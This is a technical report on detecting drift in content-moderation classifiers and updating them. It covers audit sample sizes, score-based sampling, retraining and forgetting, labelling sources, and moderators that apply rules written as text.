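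This kind of monitor, which uses only the posts and the classifier's outputs, cannot detect label drift. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirmed this with credit data. When the researchers changed only the correct labels, every label-free measure stayed the same. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a mental-health classifier and changed the incoming data as well as the correct labels. Precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, but no label-free monitor gave a reliable signal. The monitors raised occasional alarms, but they had also done so before the drift began, because they tested 22 features at each step and some crossed the threshold by chance.

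False alarms are also common. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, notes that the shifts these methods detect don't always affect performance. D3M, a monitor from *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), uses disagreement between models to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. It worked on image and healthcare data, but its statistical guarantees hold only under certain assumptions.

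Lists of new words give analysts specific terms to investigate, but the few hostile ones are hard to find among thousands of harmless ones. In *Making FETCH! Happen*, Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) gave software a fifth of the known dog whistles in a collection of posts and measured how many of the others it could find. Their own system, EarShot, looks for posts similar to those with a known dog whistle and extracts candidate terms from them.

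On seven million tweets, 10% of the suggestions from the most precise version of EarShot were correct, but it found only 2 of the 136 missing terms (1.5%). Another version, which asked a small language model to list the dog whistles directly, found 82 (60%), but an analyst would have had to read about 8,700 suggestions, fewer than 1% of them correct. The systems found no emoji and had trouble with recent terms such as "jogger", a code word from 2020. The true precision may be higher, because the test counted real new dog whistles as wrong if they weren't on an existing list. Newer language models would probably do better too.

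### How many posts does an audit need?

A random audit avoids most of these problems. Suppose prevalence is 1% and a team labels 10,000 random posts. It will find about 100 violations. If the classifier caught 80 of them, the 95% margin of error for recall is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.078,

or about 8 points, so the true recall could be anywhere between 72% and 88%.

Detecting a decline takes more data, because the earlier and later figures are both uncertain. If recall falls from r₁ to r₂, the number of violations needed in each period is

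v = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₁ − r₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the audit 80% power, meaning it would detect a real decline of this size four times out of five.

| Fall in recall | Violations per period | Random posts at 1% prevalence | Random posts at 0.29% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 75% | 1,100 | 110,000 | 380,000 |
| 80% to 70% | 290 | 29,000 | 100,000 |
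| 80% to 65% | 135 | 14,000 | 47,000 |

One person labelling 500 posts a week, about the pace of the annotators who labelled pandemic tweets, would need more than four years to label 110,000 posts. A team that labelled 10,000 posts a month could reach that total by combining 11 months of audits, but by then the classifier might have been stale for most of a year.

The 0.29% column uses the Twitter prevalence from Tonneau and colleagues, whose manual labelling effort is the largest in hate speech research. At that prevalence, their random sample of 30,000 tweets per language would contain only about 87 hateful ones, so a recall estimate of 80% would still have a margin of error of about 8 points.

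### Sampling by score

A team can label fewer posts by auditing only the unflagged ones, because it already knows from reviewers' decisions how many violations the classifier caught. In the first section's example, 200 of the 98,210 unflagged posts break the rules, a share of 0.2%. Estimating that share to within a fifth of its true value takes about 47,000 labels, according to the formula that Wei and colleagues use. The team would then know that the classifier missed between 160 and 240 posts and that its recall was between 77% and 83%. A random audit of all posts would need about 60,000 labels for the same precision.

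Using the classifier's scores can further reduce the number of labels needed. The team divides the unflagged posts into bands by score and labels a random sample from each, with more from bands where violations are common. It multiplies the share of violations in each band's sample by the number of posts in the band, and adds up the results. The best number of labels for a band is proportional to its size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of its posts that break the rules. Since p is unknown in advance, Wei and colleagues estimate it from a small pilot sample.

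The saving depends on where the missed posts are. Suppose one band contains the 4,000 posts just below the threshold and another contains the rest. The calculations below assume that the platform has many more posts in the same proportions.

| Sampling method | Missed posts just below the threshold | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of unflagged posts | Makes no difference | 47,000 |
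| Sampling by score | 150 of 200 | 21,000 |
| Sampling by score | 50 of 200 | 42,000 |

Wei and colleagues found savings of up to half on news comments and between 15% and 42% on six Reddit forums. But many violations have low scores. *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of Nigerian Twitter, found that reviewing the top 1% of tweets by score would catch 60% of the hateful ones, but reviewing the top 10% would catch only 76%. In *HateDay* (2024), catching more than 80% of hateful tweets required reviewing at least 10% of all tweets.

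New slang makes this worse because a classifier may give it a very low score, as the invented classifier did with "you gammon". If the team samples every band, the estimate stays unbiased but becomes less precise. A team that audited only the posts just below the threshold could miss most of the decline. Suppose recall falls from 80% to 65%, and the 150 extra missed posts all have low scores. The band just below the threshold still contains 150 missed posts, so the team would calculate that recall fell only from 84% (800 out of 950) to 81% (650 out of 800).

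### Daily audits at Pinterest

Pinterest has run audits like this every day for more than a year, with language models doing most of the labelling. An item's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its number of views times its risk score, and a small constant keeps even the lowest-scoring items in the running. To correct for the uneven sampling, Dobi and colleagues divide each item's contribution by its chance of selection. With a label of 1 for violating items and 0 for the rest,

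prevalence = sum of (views × label / chance) ÷ sum of (views / chance).

Using risk scores raised the share of violations in the sample 6- to 11-fold, depending on the policy. In a simulation with a stale risk score, the estimates remained accurate to within 0.3%, but their margins of error grew by 27% with moderate staleness and 63% with severe. Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day per policy, which is typically enough to detect a weekly change of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence. A larger change alerts the employee on call. The team then relabels the same items and sends experts the ones that most influence the result.

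Prevalence alone can't show whether a classifier is stale. Suppose a classifier misses 200 of 1,000 violating posts, a recall of 80%, and the number of missed posts later rises to 350. Recall may have fallen to 65%, or people may have posted 1,750 violations with recall unchanged. To tell which happened, the team also has to count the violations the classifier caught, which would be 650 in the first case and 1,400 in the second.

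Mistakes by the labellers matter more when violations are rare. If a labeller has recall r and false positive rate f, and true prevalence is θ, then

measured prevalence = rθ + f(1 − θ).

With a true prevalence of 0.1%, a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of only 0.1%, measured prevalence is 0.19%, nearly double the true figure. A team that knows its classifier's recall and false positive rate can calculate true prevalence from measured prevalence. Pinterest estimates both rates by having people check a random part of each day's sample.

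This correction fails if the labellers miss the same violations as the model. Suppose a classifier catches 650 violations and misses 350 because of a new coded term, and the labellers recognise only half of the missed ones. They would calculate a recall of 79% (650 out of 825) when it is really 65%, and a larger sample wouldn't fix the error. This is a realistic risk, since crowd workers judged only 67% of cases correctly in the dog whistle test described earlier.

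### Test sets of recent cases

Detecting a five-point fall requires 1,100 violations. A test set that is half violations needs 2,200 items to include that many, far fewer than a random audit needs. But the result applies only to the kinds of content in the set, so the team has to keep adding new kinds.

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set that experts label and regularly extend. Candidates come from user reports and the prevalence samples. A model estimates how likely each candidate is to resemble items already in the set, and the experts label those with the lowest estimates.

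Pinterest uses the set to check its language-model labellers in two ways that would also work for a classifier. The team tests the model on the newest items to see whether changing content is causing errors. It also repeats an old test with the same model, instructions and items. If that score changes, the content can't be the cause, so the team looks for a software fault. When a policy changes, experts relabel the existing items under the new rules. This shows which labels have changed and gives the team a test for label drift.

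### DriftGuard

DriftGuard, a system from Xin and colleagues, tracks several warning signs that a toxicity classifier may need updating. It compares a recent batch of comments with a reference batch and triggers an update if any warning sign exceeds its threshold.

Xin and colleagues tested it on Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites. They trained a classifier on earlier comments, then ran the classifier on 6,500 from 2017. In a second test, they trained a classifier on another set of toxic comments and ran it on DynaHate, a dataset whose annotators had tried to fool classifiers.

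| Monitor | Needs human labels | Threshold | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in overall text | No | 0.30 | 0.0775 | 0.2796 |
| Rise in share of identity attacks | Yes | 0.005 | **0.0325** | Not available |
| Rise in average identity-attack score | Yes | 0.01 | **0.0313** | Not available |
| Rise in uncertainty | No | 0.03 | 0.0065 | **0.2188** |
| Rise in average toxicity score | No | 0.03 | −0.0007 | **0.1409** |
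| Rise in share flagged as toxic | No | Not stated | −0.0011 | **0.1653** |
| Rise in missed toxic comments, as a share of all comments | Yes | 0.005 | **0.0123** | **0.1311** |

Figures in bold triggered an update. The text monitor compares how often short sequences of characters occur in two batches, and gives 0 if the frequencies are identical. Uncertainty is highest when the classifier gives a comment a 50% chance of being toxic.

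On Civil Comments, identity attacks rose by 3.25 percentage points while the overall text measure stayed far below its threshold. Xin and colleagues conclude that a general text monitor can miss a change in a specific kind of abuse. That is plausible, but the threshold of 0.30 was so high that the measure didn't reach it even when the data was switched to a completely different dataset. More worryingly, all three monitors that triggered on Civil Comments used human labels, and none of the four that work without labels triggered. A live system wouldn't have the correct labels when the comments arrived. Xin and colleagues suggest using delayed reviews or disagreement between models instead, but they didn't test how well either works.

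Triggering on any one of seven monitors also increases the risk of false alarms. If the monitors were independent and each had a 5% chance of firing without real drift, at least one would fire falsely about 30% of the time. The study has no drift-free period in which to measure the actual false alarm rate.

After an alarm, DriftGuard retrains the classifier on 800 recent examples:

- 280 toxic comments with low toxicity scores
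- 200 identity attacks that the classifier is likely to miss
- 200 acceptable comments with high toxicity scores
- 120 comments the classifier is uncertain about

It adjusts only a small set of added parameters and the final classification layer, so the update is quick. Xin and colleagues compared it with no update and with an update on 800 random examples, half of them toxic. The last column below is a check on the results. It shows missed toxic comments as a share of all comments, divided by 1 minus recall. This should equal the share of test comments that are toxic, so it should be the same in every row.

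| Civil Comments | Recall | Missed share of all comments | Toxic share this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.845 | 7.7% | 50% |
| Random examples | 0.850 | 5.0% | 33% |
| Chosen examples | 0.878 | 6.1% | 50% |

The figures in the random-example row are inconsistent with every row using the same test set. The row's accuracy and macro F1 fit a test set that is half toxic, so its 5.0% missed share is probably wrong and should be about 7.5%. With that correction, chosen examples would do better on both measures, whereas in the paper random examples have the lower missed share. The DynaHate results have a similar mismatch, with toxic shares of 55%, 43% and 55%.

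The gain in recall from 0.845 to 0.878 may not come entirely from the new examples. Xin and colleagues set the updated classifiers' thresholds using recent data but left the original classifier with a threshold based on older data. They didn't test the original classifier with a new threshold, a fix that would have taken much less work than updating the classifier.

On DynaHate, updating the classifier on chosen examples raised recall from 71.1% to 85.2%. The false positive rate, calculated from the paper's other figures, also rose, from about 63% to 71%, so much of the gain in recall came from flagging more content overall. Both false positive rates are too high to use the classifier for automatic removal.

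Choosing the 800 examples also takes many more than 800 labels, because the team has to know which comments are toxic before it can pick the ones with low scores. At 1% prevalence, it would need to label about 48,000 random posts to find 480 toxic ones. It could find them faster among user reports and posts just below the threshold, but the update would then contain few examples of abuse that users don't report and the classifier scores well below the threshold.

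## What does retraining on recent data achieve, and what does it cost?

Fine-tuning on newly labelled posts usually restores some of the accuracy a classifier has lost. Training on recent unlabelled text is cheaper and helps a model learn new words, but in most tests it did little to improve classification. A classifier retrained only on recent abuse can also become worse at detecting older kinds.

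### Two kinds of update

A classifier built on a model such as BERT has an encoder, which turns text into numbers that represent its meaning, and a small final layer, which turns those numbers into a score. Engineers pre-train the encoder on a large amount of unlabelled text, then fine-tune both parts on labelled examples.

A team can repeat either stage of training with newer data. Continued pretraining trains the encoder on recent unlabelled posts, so it learns how people use words now. Fine-tuning on new labels teaches the classifier which posts break the current rules. Only fine-tuning can deal with label drift, because unlabelled posts don't show what a new rule prohibits.

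For models like BERT, continued pretraining works by hiding words:

1. The training program takes a real post, such as "I keep forgetting to bring a mask", and hides a word, here "mask".
2. The model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap.
3. The program adjusts the model slightly, so that the hidden word would get a higher probability next time.
4. It repeats this with millions of posts.

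The team then fine-tunes again, because the old final layer no longer matches the encoder. The team can reuse its old labelled posts, so the update needs no new labels.

### What recent text teaches

In *TimeLMs*, Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022) built a series of models for Twitter. They trained RoBERTa on 90 million tweets up to the end of 2019, which took about 15 days on eight graphics processors. Every three months they trained it further on another 4.2 million tweets. In early 2020 the model's first guess for the last word of "I keep forgetting to bring a ..." was "bag". After the next update it was "mask", and by the end of the year it was "bag" again.

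They measured how well each model predicted hidden words with

pseudo-perplexity = exp(−average log probability of the hidden word).

The models were scored on how well they predicted hidden words in tweets. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every hidden word a probability of 20% would score 5. Scores were almost 10% worse on tweets written a year after a model's training data ended. Each update improved the score on the new quarter's tweets by 2% to 4%.

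Loureiro and colleagues checked how much of that improvement could come from having more data of any age. Doubling the number of tweets from the third quarter of 2021 improved the score on fourth-quarter tweets by 0.7%. Adding the same number of tweets from the fourth quarter improved it by 2.2%, so most of the benefit came from using newer tweets.

But predicting words is a different task from recognising abuse. In *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification*, Röttger and Pierrehumbert (2021) tested whether better word prediction leads to better classification. They continued BERT's pretraining on a million Reddit news comments, taken either from all 36 months of their data or from a single month. They then fine-tuned it for the task described earlier, matching comments to five political forums. The table shows macro F1 in points, where random guessing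 would score 20.

| Continued pretraining | 2,000 labels, all months | 2,000 labels, test month | 20,000 labels, all months | 20,000 labels, test month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 37.6 | 43.2 | 45.4 |
| Comments from all months | 39.1 | 40.2 | 43.8 | 46.0 |
| Comments from the test month | 39.0 | 40.4 | 43.8 | 46.1 |

Pretraining on Reddit comments helped, especially when labels were scarce, but the dates of the comments made little difference. Training on labels from the test month added between 1.1 and 2.3 points. That is an upper limit for a deployed classifier, which never has labels from the month it is about to classify.

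Röttger traced the problem to the words that the models had learned. The models improved most on names in the news, such as that of the judge Brett Kavanaugh in October 2018. People in all five forums were discussing Kavanaugh, so recognising the name didn't help a model tell the forums apart. Röttger expects continued pretraining to work better for new slurs that appear mostly in hateful posts, but the Gab data were too sparse to test this.

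### Recent labels against recent text

In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) compared the two kinds of update using GPT-2, an OpenAI model that learns by predicting the next word instead of a hidden one. One task was to guess from a tweet whether an American politician was a Republican or a Democrat. Another was to classify the scientific terms in research abstracts. The table shows F1 on the most recent test period.

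| Labels and extra text | Politicians' tweets, 2020 | Research abstracts, 2010–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Old labels | 48.4 | 57.2 |
| Old labels, old text | 47.5 | 66.4 |
| Old labels, recent text | 50.8 | 66.8 |
| Recent labels | 78.0 | 72.5 |

On the tweets, recent text added 2.4 points and recent labels added almost 30. On the abstracts, extra scientific text helped a lot, but old text worked nearly as well as recent text. The tweet result is an extreme case because the old labels also taught the model the wrong balance between the parties. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed.

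Agarwal and Nenkova continued the pretraining of BERT and RoBERTa on small amounts of recent text, then tested both models on three tasks. The best version of this method improved results in three of the six model-task pairs and made no difference or did harm in the others. New human labels improved results in all six, by 1.1 to 9.4 points, while labels generated by the model itself added 1.0 to 2.3 points.

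Ushio and Camacho-Collados found that models lost accuracy on names in tweets whether or not their pretraining text covered the test period. They couldn't make the same comparison for hate speech, because all ten models had pretraining text that covered that test period. The models still did worse on hate speech when trained without recent labels, so pretraining on text from the right period wasn't enough to prevent the loss.

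These experiments used models that are small by today's standards. A team can now start from a much larger language model and get newer vocabulary by switching to a later release, without pretraining a model itself. Labelled examples still seem to matter more than newer vocabulary. In the 2026 study of Chinese slang, training on labelled examples raised recall much more than letting the model look up current meanings. Language models have also made training examples cheaper to produce, as they did at Sangfor.

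### How much old data to keep

A team can train only on the most recent data, dropping the oldest as new data arrives (a sliding window), or keep everything (a growing training set). Florio and colleagues tried both on Italian tweets about immigrants, with and without roughly 11,000 older tweets from 2015 to 2017. The table shows macro F1 averaged over five monthly tests from October 2018 to February 2019, calculated from their monthly results.

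| Training data | Number of tweets | BERT | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2017 only | 11,000 | 0.628 | 0.570 |
| Previous month | 2,000 | 0.679 | 0.612 |
| All months since September 2018 | 2,000–10,000 | 0.689 | 0.625 |
| Previous month and 2015–2017 | 13,000 | 0.662 | 0.616 |
| All months since September 2018 and 2015–2017 | 13,000–21,000 | 0.678 | 0.625 |

Training on 2,000 tweets from the previous month worked better than training on 11,000 old ones. Using several recent months worked slightly better than using one. Adding the tweets from 2015 to 2017 made BERT worse on average and made little difference to the SVM, though those tweets also differed from the recent ones in length and annotation.

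Florio and colleagues estimate that training data for BERT should be at most six months old. Their study can't establish that limit, because it had no training tweets from the first eight months of 2018. It also can't show what happens to a training set that grows for years.

The classifiers also differed in how much they flagged, which the averages don't show. BERT caught 71% of February's hateful tweets when trained on the old data, 54% when trained on all the recent months and 34% when trained on January alone. Its false positive rates were about 24%, 9% and 4%, respectively. Only about 196 of January's tweets were hateful, and a classifier trained on few hateful examples tends to flag less. A team that switches to a short training window could therefore lose recall unless it also lowers the threshold for flagging.

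Older data can still help if it is varied. Jin and colleagues found that, on the English tweets about sexism and racism, ordinary RoBERTa scored 66.3 on the later posts, while a version with extra training on 11 hate speech and toxicity datasets scored 74.7.

### Forgetting

Including old examples in the training data also protects a classifier against forgetting. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that store what the classifier learned before. If the new examples include no antisemitic posts, training does not penalise changes that make the classifier worse at recognising them. Forgetting matters because people may return to an old slur or trick months later, as the simulated spammers did when their filter discarded its old examples.

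Much of the research from 2025 and 2026 is about adding new abilities without losing old ones. In *ContiGuard*, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) disguised English comments in nine ways, such as altering the spelling or adding distracting text. They trained BERT classifiers on one kind of disguise after another and tested them on the kinds seen so far.

| Training method | Accuracy after nine updates |
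|---|---|
| Each kind in turn | 78.3% |
| All kinds together | 85.9% |
| ContiGuard | 86.5% |
| ContiGuard without stored examples | 84.7% |
| ContiGuard without a language model's explanations | 82.0% |

Training a classifier on each kind of disguised comment in turn made it 7.6 percentage points less accurate than training on all of them together. Accuracy also ranged from 74.1% to 80.5% depending on the order of the updates. ContiGuard reduces forgetting by storing some old examples and training the new classifier to represent them as the old one did. It also uses a large language model to infer the likely meaning of disguised comments, which improved accuracy more than the stored examples did. But ContiGuard was only slightly more accurate than ordinary training on all the data, so a team that can keep its old examples may not need a special method.

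Some teams can't keep all their old training data, because of privacy rules or the cost of repeated training. In *Knowledge-guided Continual Learning for Behavioral Analytics Systems*, Senarath and Purohit (2025) tested how much keeping 500 old examples could help. They divided comments from news sites by the group they concerned, such as a religion or people with disabilities, and trained a classifier on comments about five groups, one group at a time. Its final accuracy over all five was 12.9% without stored examples and about 65% with them. Adding copies of the stored comments, with some words replaced by related words from Wiktionary, raised accuracy to 76%.

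An ordinary hate speech classifier's score would not fall as far as 12.9%. In this test each group had its own labels, so the classifier had to identify the group as well as the abuse. A classifier that used only the last group's labels would get every other group wrong, even if it could still recognise abuse. Wiktionary helped, but its definitions added little, since choosing replacements by meaning gave 76.2% and choosing them at random gave 75.9%.

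Forgetting affects misinformation detectors as well as hate speech classifiers. In *Remember Past, Anticipate Future* (2025), a detector's accuracy on a news event usually peaked just after training on that event, then declined as the detector was trained on others.

Continued pretraining on general text seems much safer than retraining on examples of one new threat. After seven more quarterly updates, the Twitter model from Loureiro and colleagues predicted words in tweets from early 2020 slightly better than the version trained only on tweets up to that point. A broad sample of tweets still contains most of the old vocabulary, but a batch of examples of one new threat may contain almost none of the old abuse.

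### Where the labels come from

Labelling takes time and can harm the people who do it. Röttger notes that moderators often live in the Global South and work for outsourcing companies that do little to protect their wellbeing, and that some have developed severe mental health problems. Searching for abusive examples instead of sampling at random produces more useful training data from the same number of labels, but annotators then read far more abuse.

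Feedback that a platform already has, such as user reports and past moderation decisions, is a cheaper source of labels, but it can be biased. Reviewers mostly see what the old classifier flagged. If the team treats everything else as acceptable, any abuse the classifier missed goes into the training data with the wrong label.

People can also manipulate feedback. Suppose 50 labelled posts contain an activist group's slogan, and 5 of them break the rules. Opponents then report 100 harmless posts with the slogan, and the team labels those posts as violations without checking them. The share of slogan posts labelled as violations rises from 10% to 70% (105 of 150), and the next classifier may learn to flag the slogan itself. Having reviewers check reports before they enter the training data would prevent most of this, but it uses part of the labelling budget.

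Outside researchers also depend on platforms for the posts themselves. Many datasets contain only tweet identification numbers, so researchers have to download the text again. When Jin and colleagues did this for the Italian dataset in their comparison, 3,962 of 6,928 tweets remained after they had also removed duplicates. Röttger points out that moderation makes hate speech hard to find long after people post it, so the tweets that are no longer available may include a disproportionate share of the hateful examples that matter most for a benchmark.

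### How to spend 5,000 labels a month

The annotators who labelled pandemic tweets each produced 500 labels a week. At that pace, one person would need ten weeks to produce 5,000 labels. Producing that many every month would take two or three people, or about five if two people label each post.

The numbers in this example are all invented. Suppose 1% of posts break the rules and the classifier catches 80% of them. A new coded term appears in one post in 10,000, and the classifier gives those posts very low scores. The team could label random posts, uncertain cases near the threshold, or suspected misses that users and investigators have reported. The table assumes that 20% of the uncertain cases and 30% of the suspected misses break the rules, and that 4% of the suspected misses contain the new term.

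| What the team labels | Violating posts | Violating posts the classifier missed | Posts with the new term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 random posts | 50 | 10 | 0 or 1 |
| 5,000 uncertain cases | 1,000 | 450 | Almost none |
| 5,000 suspected misses | 1,500 | 1,500 | 200 |

Random posts are best for measurement but a poor source of training examples, as 99% of them are acceptable.

Retraining on cases the classifier is uncertain about helps it with borderline examples of abuse it already partly recognises. This does almost nothing for the new term, because the classifier is confident that posts containing it are harmless.

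Labelling posts that the classifier is suspected of missing is the fastest way to teach it the new term. This works only after someone has noticed the term, so it favours the kinds of abuse that people report. The team should also keep harmless posts that contain the term, or the classifier may learn that every use of it is abusive. Annotators labelling suspected misses would read 30 times as many violating posts as they would with random sampling.

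Mixing the three sampling methods avoids the worst gaps. The team could use 1,000 labels on random posts, 1,500 on uncertain cases and 2,500 on suspected misses. That would give it about 1,060 violating posts, including 750 from the suspected misses, and about 100 posts with the new term. DriftGuard selects its 800 examples in a similar way, but also reserves some for false alarms.

The team should keep the random posts out of the training data because it needs them to test the classifier and set the threshold. About 26% of the other 4,000 posts break the rules, compared with 1% on the platform, so a classifier trained only on those posts would give scores that are far too high. If those posts were otherwise typical, a score of 50% would correspond to a real probability of about 3%. A month's random posts include 990 acceptable ones, enough for a rough estimate of the false positive rate,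 but only about ten violating ones, far too few to measure recall.

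## Can a moderator that reads the written rules be updated without retraining?

A policy-conditioned moderator is a language model that reads the rules along with each item, so when a rule changes, a team can update the moderator by editing the text instead of retraining the model. But these models don't always follow the text when it conflicts with what they learned in training, and small changes in wording can unintentionally alter other verdicts. A new rule also can't teach a model what an unfamiliar insult means.

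### One post, two rules

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, describe how Meta's researchers build the input by joining three pieces of text:

input = instruction + policy + content.

The model writes out its reasoning, then gives a verdict and a probability that the content breaks the policy. The platform can compare that probability with a threshold, as it would with an ordinary classifier's score.

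Suppose a neighbourhood forum decides to allow rude criticism of politicians. The example is invented.

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Decide whether the comment breaks the policy. Explain, then answer yes or no. | Same |
| Policy | Don't insult a named person. | Don't insult a named person. Criticism of how elected officials do their job is allowed, even if it is rude. |
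| Content | "Mayor Ellis is a useless clown who can't fix a pothole." | Same |
| Correct verdict | Yes, it insults a named person. | No, it criticises an official's work. |

The forum doesn't have to label any posts or train anything, whereas an ordinary classifier would need new labels for rude comments about officials. If a platform rewrote its rules, as Meta did in January 2025, a policy-conditioned moderator could in principle apply the new ones the same day.

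A general-purpose chatbot model can moderate from written rules, but several developers have trained models specifically for this, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, Zentropi's CoPE, DynaGuard and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5. Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues (2025), in *PAM*, explain that DynaGuard's developers trained it on a large set of computer-written policies and on existing safety datasets. The aim is to teach the model how to apply a policy, including one it has never seen.

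The newest of the four is a small model, with four billion parameters, that also accepts images. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average F1 of 0.85 on two tests with custom policies, compared with 0.83 for the best competing model. The average was the same whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning first. Writing out the reasoning made the model slower, so Singh and colleagues recommend it for audits and policy reviews, not for checks that have to be fast.

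### How much depends on the wording?

Palla, Redondo García and colleagues tested how sensitive a model is to the way a policy is written in *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025). Moderators at a large music platform labelled 2,115 requests that users had typed to create playlists. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sort requests into categories such as hate, self-harm and not violating. They rewrote the policy in several styles while trying to keep its meaning the same.

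A version of the rules with sections and bullet points gave the highest accuracy, and a wordy version gave the lowest. Two other versions, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter sentences, had almost the same average accuracy (78.9% and 79.0%), but they labeled some requests differently, and their accuracy differed from category to category.

Two prompts with similar accuracy can still disagree on many items. If each is right on 79% of items, they could disagree on anything from almost none to 42%, depending on how much their errors overlap. A team that compares only overall accuracy before and after an edit could therefore miss many changed decisions. It would learn more by running both versions on the same posts and reading those where the verdict changed, especially posts unrelated to the edited rule.

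An ordinary classifier learns a policy from thousands of labelled examples, so one badly chosen example has little effect. Palla and colleagues point out that a prompt lacks this protection, because a single text has to convey the whole policy. It can also be hard to tell whether a wrong verdict comes from the policy's wording or from the model's interpretation of it. They recommend recording every change to the prompt, the reason for it and the resulting outputs.

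More detail in the policy usually helps. When Palla and colleagues gradually added facts and examples, average accuracy rose, although some categories benefited more than others. They also cite research in which long inputs made language models less accurate, so a team can't assume every added paragraph will help.

### Do models follow the text or their own idea of harm?

A model that already classifies threats as harmful will flag them with or without the policy. To test whether the policy text affects the model's decisions, researchers have to change the text and keep everything else the same.

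In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed one section at a time from an advertising company's policy, leaving the rest of the policy and the model unchanged. Without the relevant section, F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.50 for advertisements with financial claims and from 0.92 to 0.79 for exploitative advertisements. The model clearly used the text, most of all where the company had its own detailed rules that an outsider couldn't guess.

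They also had a language model draft replacement sections from web searches. The draft on exploitative advertisements reached an F1 of 0.91, almost as good as the experts' section, but the one on financial claims reached only 0.60. A team can therefore get help writing general rules, but it still has to write down its own standards.

In those tests, the policy supplied information the model lacked. Models have more trouble following a policy that contradicts their training. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same images under five policies. The test has about 60 pairs of images, each a harmful image and a copy edited to remove the harmful part. The most permissive policy allows offensive, shocking and sexual images, and none of the test images violate it. The strictest bans even a picture of a kiss, and 59% of the images violate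 it.

The table compares some of the models with two imaginary programs that ignore the policy. The programs' scores follow from the share of violating images.

| Model or program | Most permissive policy, accuracy | Strictest policy, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Program that flags everything | 0 | 74 |
| GLM-4V-9B | 0 | 73 |
| Program that flags nothing | 100 | 0 |
| Llama Guard | 100 | 0 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 16 | 52 |
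| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47 | 70 |
| Best model from Piao and colleagues | 54 | 66 |

On these two policies, GLM-4V-9B did about as well as a program that flags every image, and Llama Guard did exactly as well as one that flags none. Even the best model from Piao and colleagues flagged nearly half the images under a policy that allowed all of them. That policy's wording may explain some of these errors, since it mentions incitement and targeted harassment as limits. These models are also small by current standards, so larger ones may do much better.

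Training on one policy can make a model worse at following others. When Piao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the most permissive of five policies, it classified every image as safe under all five. A company that fine-tunes a policy-conditioned moderator on its current rules could therefore lose the ability to update those rules without retraining.

In *GSPR*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested the same ability by asking models to name the rule that a text broke. The results below are averages over four tests with lists of rules that their own model, also called GSPR, had not seen in training.

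| Model | Correct verdict | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 92% | 6% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89% | 71% |
| GSPR | 93% | 80% |

Llama Guard 3 correctly judged whether a text was harmful in 92% of cases but gave the right rule in only 6%. Li and colleagues found that it kept answering in its own fixed format, so the 6% partly measures an inability to follow instructions. But the result also means that a high score for verdicts is poor evidence that a model has read the policy. Judging by the accuracy and F1 scores, one of the four tests contained only harmful texts, so a program that flagged everything would have got every verdict right. Qwen3Guard got 99% of the verdicts right on that test but never named the correct rule.

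GSPR did better because of how Li and colleagues trained it. They used 167 rules from 19 lists and showed the model a varying selection with each example, so it couldn't succeed by memorising one list. They rewarded it both for naming the right rule and for reaching the right verdict.

A cleaner test would reverse a rule. Suppose a model judges the same posts first under a rule and then under its exact opposite. A model that ignores the text gives the same verdicts both times, so if it is right on 90% of posts in the first round, it is right on 10% in the second, an average of 50%. If it correctly follows the text on a share s of posts and ignores it on the rest, then

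average accuracy = s + 0.5(1 − s), which gives s = 2 × average accuracy − 1.

An average of 80% would mean the text determined only 60% of the verdicts. None of these studies reversed a rule in this way. The most permissive image policy comes closest, because it allows things that models learn to treat as harmful.

### A rule change on RedNote

*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how a rule change affects several kinds of moderator. Most of the researchers work for Xiaohongshu, the company behind the Chinese platform RedNote. They collected 50,000 public posts about conflict between men and women, and 20 experienced moderators labelled them safe, low risk, medium risk or high risk.

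To simulate a rule change, the company's safety experts wrote four exemptions for sadness or frustration without hostility, constructive views, legal education, and factual discussion of one individual. A post about missing a former boyfriend, for example, could move to a lower risk level. The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts, or 20%, while the posts stayed the same.

CaseLaw, the system the researchers propose, doesn't read a policy. It compares each new post with old decisions:

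1. A model called NoteCap describes the post in a fixed format. It quotes the riskiest passages and states the main claim, the topic and the type of expression.
2. A second model turns the description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The system finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000 labelled posts.
4. Each case votes for its own label, but only if it is similar enough to the new post. The label with the most votes wins. If no case is similar enough, a person decides.

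When a rule changes, moderators search the library for affected cases and relabel them. Neither model needs retraining. The table shows precision and recall averaged over the four risk levels.

| System | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, no examples | 49.8 / 49.8 | 45.9 / 46.1 |
| Prompted model, examples with old labels | 64.9 / 64.9 | 54.1 / 53.8 |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2 / 76.6 | 65.1 / 65.6 |
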